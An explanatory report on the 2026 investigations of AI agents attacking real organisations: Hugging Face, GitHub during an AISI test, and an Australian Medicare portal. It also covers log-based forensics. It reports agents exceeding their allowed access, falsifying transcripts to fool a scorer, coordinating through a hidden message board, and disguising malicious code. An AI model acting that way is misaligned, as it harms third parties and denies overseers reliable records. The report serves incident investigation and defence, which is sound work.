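Let p be the probability of sensitive access before anyone searched, and d the chance that the search would have found it. If the search finds nothing and never raises a false alarm, the new probability is:

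p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 10%. All the numbers here are invented.

| Chance that the search would have found the access | Probability of sensitive access after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 95% | About 0.6% |
| 50% | About 5% |
| 10% | About 9% |

Finding no sign of sensitive access is very reassuring when the records are nearly complete, but means little when they are poor. Missing records do not make such access any more likely than it was at the start, so it is also a mistake to treat each deleted message as a sign of stolen data.

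The public scans are a fair sample of the rest if agents moved into private accounts for reasons unrelated to what they were fetching. But if they moved when they were about to do something forbidden, the public scans would leave out the worst activity, and d would be very low for the cases investigators care about.

Clearing 55 organisations is also much harder than clearing one. If each still had a 1% chance of having exposed something sensitive, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one had done so would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁵, or about 42%.

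Antena 3 and Yeni Şafak report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said the agents had accessed no private information. The SEC can check its own servers, which the outside investigators could not do. Those servers should have received every request, including any that came through a private account or sent its result to an expired message. The SEC doesn't need to work out which visitors were agents, because it can check whether anyone without permission received a non-public file. Its statement is therefore much better evidence about its own systems than a public scan that finds no such access. The statement would be stronger if the SEC had said which servers it checked, how far back its logs went and whether they included any test servers.

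The CDC, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic did not respond to the *Financial Times*, so outsiders have only the incomplete public record for them. That may not be enough. According to Smalley, the data that agents accessed in Australia's Medicare health programme included non-public information, and the public learned of the breach from the prime minister.

Majid also warned that the delay between the agents' actions and OpenAI's disclosures could hamper a thorough investigation. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports on a list of 59 agent incidents compiled by the security company Manifold, in which the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. A message that expires after 12 hours would be lost even if the developer disclosed the incident the next day, so only the developer or the service could have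 saved it. Faster disclosure would help more with preserving the targets' logs. A site that keeps its logs for 60 days would have lost those from the first day of an incident if it was told after 70 days, but would still have all of them if it was told within a month.

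## Hugging Face: tracing an attack through the developer's transcripts

Outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had access to transcripts from the agents' developer, unlike those in the cases described so far. Hugging Face noticed the attack within days and kept a long record of it, but could not tell who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July 2026, and later let three outside investigators study about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts.

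### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intruder that used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines. The intruder then collected credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face uses a language model to help sort its security alerts, and it caught the intrusion by connecting several alerts. It then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the log was full of real attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines.

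Hugging Face concluded that AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The log contained many thousands of small actions from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and the agents passed instructions through public web services. The company said it did not know which model the agents used. It thought somebody might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used a downloadable model that had none. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (20 July 2026) still described the attacker only as an "AI agent framework".

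The source addresses were little help because the agents had launched much of the attack from another organisation's sandbox, hosted by the cloud company Modal. Some requests came directly from OpenAI, and on 10 July Hugging Face's systems rejected some agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its address in the logs would not have looked suspicious by itself.

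On 27 July Hugging Face published a fuller timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions that the company was "able to recover". According to an excerpt in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian), the actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and the company reconstructed them from the agents' logs on a code sandbox. Using those logs would explain why the record starts two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and it means the record may leave out actions the agents took by other routes.

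### How OpenAI found the connection

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives these dates.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems; OpenAI links it to a test of its agents, but not to Hugging Face |
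| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, contacts the company and realises that the two cases are probably connected |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses that its agents were involved |

Accounts can differ by a day on when OpenAI found out, because it detected its agents' activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July. Accounts also differ on when the two companies first made contact. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists the contact under 16 July, based on a video of an OpenAI talk. The technical report is probably more reliable here, because it explicitly puts the contact on the day after the disclosure.

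Three matching details connected the two investigations. OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials in an account on an outside storage platform, which it calls Organization 1. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two in response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server, from which OpenAI's agents installed software.

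The credentials are the weakest evidence of the three, because Hugging Face was replacing many credentials as a precaution and the agents had found some users' credentials in public, where another attacker could also have found them. The storage account is stronger evidence, although the agents had entered it with a credential that was already public, so a second intruder could in principle have done the same. The hostname is the hardest to explain as a coincidence, because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own research. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the hostname. If Hugging Face had the hostname before 16 July, it either did not recognise the name or did not think this was enough evidence to name a company.

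OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face partly by luck, because the alert of 19 July was about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious network activity to agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI fixed the weakness and restarted its tests of the agents' hacking skills on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company failed to act on. The agents' transcripts recorded the attack from the start, but OpenAI took nine days to connect those transcripts with Hugging Face.

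### What the transcripts added

The fullest account of the transcripts is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July.

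The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to use a particular software vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, which makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of those with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave messages for one another on Artifactory, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

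Each transcript covers a single run, so it links each action to one agent. From outside, Hugging Face could see that a malicious dataset had exposed files on its servers. The transcripts show that an agent calling itself 38148c found this method at about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, that another agent reproduced it and posted the result, and that hundreds of others then joined in. At about 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers.

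According to the transcripts, about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, running with reduced safeguards.

Wijk and colleagues found from the recorded reasoning that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the right answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its answer in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face instead believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. This was a sensible guess, because the agents were looking for data about the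 test.

The agents' reasoning also shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it".

Run-level records can also help investigators tell separate incidents apart. On 13 and 26 May, OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face, and on 26 May they also set up a repository there. An investigator with only Hugging Face's logs might reasonably conclude that the agents were preparing for the July attack. OpenAI says the 26 May activity came from an unrelated research workload and that it has no evidence of a connection.

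### Counting agents and classifying messages

To find the agents that had used the main message board, OpenAI searched its transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location and the two letters that normally began agents' messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, which is presumably the basis for the figure of about 1,200 agents. Counting transcripts is more reliable than counting names. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Two agents with the same task had used versions of the name.

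The investigators then had GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts and mark any in which an agent attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped with the attack, for example by searching for exposed credentials. This gave the figure of about 700 agents. Some of them may never have connected to Hugging Face's servers, so 700 is probably too high as a count of intruders. But the analysis covered only agents that had used the message board, so it would have missed any that attacked alone.

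OpenAI's copy of the board had about 1.2 million entries in the agents' usual format, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to post. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They thought the entries they could not classify probably contained a few thousand more, which would bring the total to over 70,000.

Agents often began a message with a word such as "ASK", "RESULT" or "HOLD", so the investigators could sort most messages by searching for these words. The counts for 7 to 13 July, excluding files, were as follows.

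| Type of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as asking others to wait | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

These numbers add up to about 70,300, not 63,000, so the two counts probably used slightly different definitions. The investigators also left about 75,000 entries uncategorised, most of which looked like more file fragments.

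The first word of a message does not show which project it belonged to, so the investigators had AI models read the messages alongside the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. They estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face. This method found about 110,000 messages instead of 70,000, partly because it included messages that agents had failed to post. The percentages are therefore more useful than the totals.

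### How complete the evidence was

The investigators' first dataset was incomplete. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, they picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to a transcript they had. OpenAI found six in a more careful search. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and concluded that the dataset covered roughly 30% of the activity.

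OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them the 1,196 transcripts from its search for users of the board, some of which they already had. They repeated the test with another 100 messages. This time an AI agent found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable writer of six more. The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the messages. Their conclusion is reasonable, because if the true figure were only 95%, a random sample of 100 would have at most one untraced message, as this one did, about 4% of the time.

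Even so, many transcripts had gaps. Some stopped early, and others lost a period of activity when the agent's computing environment reset. One agent later found messages it had written but did not remember sending. The investigators think their transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The transcripts did not record when each action happened, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, and estimated the times in between by assuming that every step took equally long. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:10 at step 120, for example, this method would put step 105 at 10:02:30. But if step 101 was an eight-minute download, step 105 would really have happened after 10:08.

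The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the hidden time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The test probably overstates the method's accuracy, because most of the hidden times were close to other known times.

These errors hardly affect the account of the attack, but they make it harder to match a transcript with Hugging Face's log by time alone. The log averages nearly three actions a minute, and must have recorded many more in the busiest hours, so a match would also have to use the text of the command.

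Questions outside the investigation's scope included how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI responded, whether the agents attacked unrelated targets, and what they did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a new Artifactory server and erased the old messages.

### Falsified transcripts

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), agents falsified the record of an action or its result. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and rarely considered how to deceive people. They also seemed uninterested in falsifying their recorded reasoning, where some openly celebrated when a test worked.

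The true number is probably higher than 96, because the search missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had done this. More skilful falsifications would also be harder to find. The investigators looked for subtle or extensive cases and found none, but could not rule them out.

One false entry in a transcript of thousands of actions makes little difference to the overall history of the attack, but it can seriously mislead an investigator who is tracing one particular action. Suppose Hugging Face's log shows a harmful request at 12:10, but the transcript of the only likely agent falsely shows a harmless command at that time. The investigator might rule out the agent that sent the request and look for another.

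Developers therefore need some records that agents cannot change. A log on a separate network gateway could show that a request left the agent's machine even if the transcript omits it. Hugging Face's own log can do the same for requests that reached its servers. An agent would find it much harder to falsify both logs and its transcript consistently.

The same problem affects the copy of the message board, which OpenAI made on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of the cluster that stored the messages. Agents had sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, but the investigators saw no attempt succeed and thought it unlikely that anyone had seriously altered the copy. They could have checked the copy if OpenAI had automatically sent each new message to storage that the agents could not reach.

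### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and supplied all the data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the narrower period of 7 to 13 July, from which nearly all the transcripts came. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled ones METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

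OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They used this up on the investigation, so it does not seem like much of an incentive to go easy on OpenAI. The wish to be invited back may be a stronger incentive. They acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected concern that other developers might stop asking for outside reviews, although they stand by their conclusions. They also published findings embarrassing for OpenAI and described the weaknesses in its first dataset, which is good evidence that they were not simply repeating the company's account.

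Relying on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading is a more serious weakness. The model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Its analysis also tended to adopt the agents' point of view. In one case, an agent gave a malicious code change an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They could have tested for this bias by having another developer's model read a sample of the transcripts, although OpenAI might not have agreed to share them.

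OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. CrowdStrike's check is weaker as independent evidence because the company was working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

Outsiders can be confident that the agents belonged to OpenAI, because the company admitted it even though this hurt it considerably, and Hugging Face had matching evidence. They can also check some details of the attack. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security firm HiddenLayer, examines more than 500 items that the agents left in public repositories. But outsiders cannot check the number of agents, the number of messages or the agents' reasons without OpenAI's data.

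Hugging Face's log could provide another way to check whether the transcripts are complete. The investigators measured completeness by starting from messages on OpenAI's board, so they could not detect agents that never used it. Someone with access to both companies' records could instead take 100 random actions from Hugging Face's log and look for them in the transcripts. A missing action might mean that an agent had acted alone, that the log entry was falsified, or that the transcripts had a gap.

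## A UK safety test and an Australian government portal

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers and announced it within days, so OpenAI knew it had something to look for. In two other cases from the summer of 2026, the organisation running the agents had to discover their wrongdoing from its own systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered it within about three days of the first action. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, and four more weeks to tell the agency responsible for the site.

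### How AISI found out

AISI was testing how well AI models can hack. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack, using seven models and 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents could therefore reach real organisations without having to break out of anything. Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets under these conditions.

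On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides a user's address. An agent was using Tor to get past some restrictions on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. Tor hid the agent's origin from GitHub but made the traffic stand out on AISI's network, where staff could see which machine it came from.

The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert.

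That hour does not include the time before the alert. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, so agents may have been acting on the live internet for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The alert might have come much later if the agent had not used Tor.

Stopping the machines also could not undo what the agents had done elsewhere. They had left accounts, messages and code on GitHub, and one had sent files to strangers through a transfer service. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the material and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI published its account of the incident by 5 August, eight days after the alert.

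### Matching the actions to models

Over the following days, AISI searched the transcripts of all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. AISI knew which model it had used in each run, so it needed only the transcript to match an action to a model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
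| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took such actions in about a fifth of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These figures are a poor guide to how the two models compare in general, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge within the rules. An uneven split of these runs between models would also distort the comparison.

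Producing this table from GitHub's records alone would have been very hard. The agent that proposed the malicious change also created a second account, which it used to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. Later agents reused existing accounts, so accounts did not correspond one-to-one with runs.

One GitHub user publicly warned that the code was malware, and a maintainer of the project refused to accept it. But nothing in AISI's account suggests that either could have known the code came from a British government test.

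The transcripts were less useful for establishing intent. AISI could not tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. When someone challenged the malicious change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This is good evidence that it wanted to deceive its readers, but it might have thought they were part of the test. AISI planned an independent review by METR, one of the organisations that had examined the Hugging Face transcripts.

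### The break-in at the Medicare portal

The Australian case began when OpenAI had an agent look up public spending on medicines during an internal evaluation. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, whose website was also probed by agents through the link scanner that week. When that attempt failed, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, provides the portal mainly for researchers who need aggregate figures.

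In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by *The Guardian*, adds the dates when Services Australia contacted OpenAI and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security agency.

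| 2026, Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff see the email |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the vulnerability is real |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, and the agency notifies the Signals Directorate |
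| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Australia publicly discloses the intrusion |

Most accounts date the intrusion to 18 June rather than 19 June. Both dates are correct, because 4–5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia was 6–7 pm on 18 June in UTC. Someone who knew only the 18 June date could therefore search a log kept in local time and find no record of the intrusion.

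### What Services Australia could see

Services Australia does not seem to have noticed the intrusion before OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed before a parliamentary committee on AI that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agency's staff also began by checking whether the vulnerability existed, which suggests they were not already investigating an attack.

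It is less clear what the portal's logs recorded. In a press conference covered by Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese said that "blocks" had told the agent "no". Web servers normally log the requests they refuse, so the agency's own records may have included the refusals. But Albanese could also have been relying on OpenAI's description. The Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation, and a government taskforce carried out a rapid review. The government had not released the full review by 10 November, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

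Even a complete log might have been hard to interpret. OpenAI explained in its email that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. If the agent sent these instructions as form text, the log would have omitted them and might have shown only successful requests for reports. If the instructions were in the web address, the log would have contained some strange addresses. Public websites receive many of those from failed automated attacks, so somebody would still have had to notice that these had worked.

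The agent left one trace that should be easier to recognise, a small test file that it created on the server and read back. If the file or a backup of it survived, its name and creation time could link the server's records to one transcript, much as "heron-4417" did in the invented example.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. But OpenAI's transcripts cover only its own agents. The vulnerability still existed when Services Australia tested for it in September, so other intruders could have used it too, and only the government's records could show whether any did.

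### Why the notice took 83 days

For the first 54 days, OpenAI had not reviewed its transcript of the run, and Services Australia may have had log entries that it could not interpret. The agency did not know about the intrusion or which company to ask about it. OpenAI could have learned the victim's name from the transcript, but nothing had drawn its attention to that run.

OpenAI found the run through a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. According to Information Age, the review spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That is too many for people to read, so OpenAI has its models help. Around the start of October, it said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated processors to review around 50 petabytes of data.

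Automated searches on this scale produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two billion runs include 2,000 serious incidents. If a model catches 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000, it would flag 1,800 real incidents and about 200,000 harmless runs. Fewer than one in 100 flagged runs would be a real incident, and investigators would have to check all of them before contacting anyone.

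This partly supports OpenAI's explanation for the next 29 days, between documenting the intrusion and sending the email. The company told ITPro that it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). A hasty notice can send a security team looking for an intrusion that never happened. But once OpenAI had documented the intrusion, it could have sent a short warning with the details marked as provisional. The delay left the vulnerability open for longer, and more of the agency's logs could expire in that time. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

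OpenAI then sent the notice to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber-security coordinator. OpenAI had more direct contacts in the government, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles earlier that month.

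The agency was also slow to respond. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in the email, but Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia waited 12 days to ask for details. With the exact times, source addresses and requests from the transcript, its staff could have gone straight to the relevant log entries.

The government's first assessment of other sites was also incomplete. In September, Marles said the agents' interactions with three other sites, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau's, appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the premier of New South Wales said an agent had got into one of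 the bureau's research databases.

### What OpenAI has changed

By 6 October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. Asymmetric Security had named 55 targeted websites from public records. The two counts are not directly comparable, because OpenAI may not have needed to notify many of the 55 sites, and incidents at some of the organisations it did notify may have left no public trace. Still, OpenAI's larger count is a reason to think that outsiders have missed much of the activity.

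Kwon said that OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. According to Infobae, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records. Outsiders cannot easily judge how reliably either company's search would have detected an intrusion.

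Models from companies other than OpenAI, including Anthropic, Meta and Google, also reached real organisations during external tests, which made it necessary to settle whose records and duties applied.

On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published the disclosure framework it had promised after the wiki incident. The six cases it disclosed that day did not include the Medicare intrusion. Counting from 12 August, the framework's limits of six and twelve business days would have expired on 20 and 28 August, though its exception for complex cases might have applied. A publication deadline doesn't ensure that the victim gets an early private warning.

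Faster detection probably helps more. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one interacts with the internet in an unexpected way. He said this allowed the company to notify New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours.

### Mandatory reporting

Until now, AI companies in Australia have decided for themselves whether to report what their agents do, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament. On 10 November, Albanese announced that the government had accepted all the recommendations of its rapid review, including mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and create a regulator that can impose significant penalties.

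HeadTopics reports that there were 18 recommendations and that companies would have to meet a deadline, though the government had not said how long they would have. The review also called for clearer rules on how government agencies report and escalate incidents, because Services Australia had taken four days to investigate the notice and report it to the Signals Directorate.

A deadline of 48 hours from discovery would have brought OpenAI's email forward from 10 September to 14 August. Services Australia would still have heard about the intrusion 56 days after it happened, because most of the delay came before OpenAI knew. A deadline that starts at discovery could also discourage developers from searching their old transcripts, since they would have to report anything they found. The government expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which would reduce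 this problem but would not help with an intrusion that the developer never looked for.

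## What cloud providers can trace, and who can ask them

The company that rented out the machine may have a record of what an agent's run connected to, even if the developer never reads the transcript. Outsiders who looked up an agent's source address could often identify only the cloud provider. The provider can usually identify the customer, but the website has to supply enough detail about the connection, and the provider has to be willing or obliged to answer.

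### From a virtual machine to a website

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. Suppose an agent runs on a virtual machine with the private address 10.0.0.6. This address works only inside the customer's own network, and many other networks use the same one. When the agent opens a connection to a website, the machine picks a port number, say 36776, to distinguish that connection from its other connections.

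At the edge of the network, a gateway replaces 10.0.0.6 with a public egress address, 203.0.113.24, and the port with one of its own, such as 50112. It records the change in a table so it can send the website's replies back to the right machine. The website sees only the new address and port. Once the connection closes, the gateway can delete the table entry and give port 50112 to another machine. If nobody has saved the entry, the port can't be used to find the sender.

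If every machine behind the gateway belongs to one customer, the address and date are enough to find the account without the port. But a provider, or a company that resells its machines, may put several customers behind one address. It then needs the port and the time to tell them apart.

Durand and colleagues recommend that servers log times in UTC, because people may lose track of the time zone when passing the information on. The Medicare intrusion illustrates the risk, with one date given in UTC and another in eastern Australian time. They also recommend setting server clocks from a traceable source. Their advice also covers load balancers, since a server behind one may log only the balancer's connection and not the visitor's. A network that shares addresses needs to keep matching records, because even a perfect website log can't be used to trace a visitor without the gateway's table.

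### Three tenants and a fast clock

In this invented example, three tenants (customers of a cloud provider) share the egress address 203.0.113.24. The provider has saved these gateway entries, which do not include the sites the tenants contacted.

| Tenant | Port at the shared address | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50112 | 14:04:00 | 14:04:03 |
| B | 50347 | 14:05:29 | 14:05:32 |
| A | 50190 | 14:07:40 | 14:07:43 |
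| C | 50266 | 14:09:08 | 14:09:12 |

A website logs two requests from the shared address, at 14:05:30 and 14:09:10, but does not record their ports. Both requests contain the rare string "heron-4417". Tenant A sent them, and the website's clock is 90 seconds fast.

If the website reports only the first request, the provider will find that B was the only tenant with a connection open at 14:05:30. It might suspend B's account, and its own records would not reveal the mistake.

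The second request helps to correct this. Its timestamp points to C, but two requests with the same rare string probably came from one sender, and neither B nor C had a connection open at both times. The clock error affects both entries equally, so the interval of 3 minutes and 40 seconds between them is still correct. Tenant A opened two connections exactly that far apart, and both match the requests if the website's clock was 90 seconds fast.

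If the website had logged source port 50112 for the first request, the provider could have identified A more quickly, and the difference between the two times would have revealed the clock error. This works only if the gateway did not reuse the port too soon. If it had given port 50112 to B at 14:05:28, the provider would have matched both the port and the wrong time to B.

On a busy gateway, two requests would not be enough. Suppose 100 other tenants share the address, each has a connection open 5% of the time, and the provider tries 60 possible clock errors. If the connections are independent, the expected number of false matches for k requests is:

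100 × 60 × 0.05ᵏ

This gives 15 false matches for two requests, fewer than one for three, and about 0.002 for five. Agents that start work at the same moment aren't independent, so the real numbers could be higher.

It is better to measure the clock error directly. An investigator can compare the server's clock with the true time today, but the error may have been different on the day of the incident. A visit from that day that someone else also timed would be better evidence. For example, if a web archive saved a page from the site that day, the capture time recorded by the archive and the time of the same visit in the site's log should differ by roughly the clock error.

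### What customers can log

A flow log lists a network's connections but not their contents. Azure customers have to turn on flow logging themselves. According to Microsoft, an administrator can enable it for a whole virtual network, part of one, or a single machine's network interface, so a log can have large gaps because of how the administrator set it up.

According to Microsoft's *Virtual network flow logs*, each entry contains the time, both addresses, both ports, the protocol, the direction and the amount of data. In one sample entry, a machine at 10.0.0.6 connects to an outside server on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web pages. The connection lasts about five and a half seconds, and the machine sends 2,217 bytes and receives 32,466.

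The log has no field for the page requested or the text sent. For the invented hospital-bed download, it would record the website's address but not "heron-4417". The count of bytes received would be somewhat higher than 48,213, because Microsoft includes the packet headers. If an agent fetched a hundred pages over one connection, the log would list them as a single flow. For a long connection, it would add an entry every five minutes giving the data transferred since the previous one, so an investigator would have to add the entries up to get the total.

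The sample's source address is the machine's private one, which the website never sees. If a gateway further along also changes the port, the two logs share neither the source address nor the source port. An investigator without the gateway's table then has to match their entries by the website's address, the time and the amount of data. This works well for a large file of unusual size, but poorly for thousands of small requests to the same site.

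The encryption field in Microsoft's sample flow log covers only Azure's own encryption between machines. The sample marks connections to port 443 as unencrypted, but they may still have used the separate layer of encryption for web pages, which the log does not record. If they did, the provider would normally be unable to recover their contents from the network, however long it kept its records.

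#### How long the logs last

The customer largely decides how long flow logs are kept. According to Cloudaware, which sells cloud-management software, Azure keeps logs set up from its command line indefinitely by default, while customers who use the web portal have to choose a period. Cloudaware's audit rule flags any limit shorter than 90 days.

Even keeping logs for 90 days can be too short. Log entries from the Medicare intrusion on 19 June would still have existed when OpenAI sent its notice on 10 September, but they would have expired around 17 September, five days before Services Australia asked OpenAI for details.

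Cost is probably not the main reason customers, at least small ones, leave the logs off. Microsoft includes 5 GB of logs a month free, not counting storage. In Microsoft's sample log, a short connection takes up about 140 characters, so 5 GB would hold about 35 million of them, ignoring the surrounding text. A developer running agents on thousands of machines could exceed this, but should be able to afford the extra charge.

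The logs go to a storage account owned by the customer's organisation, so the customer can delete them. An agent with enough control over the account could also delete them, so a developer should keep a copy where its agents' machines cannot reach it.

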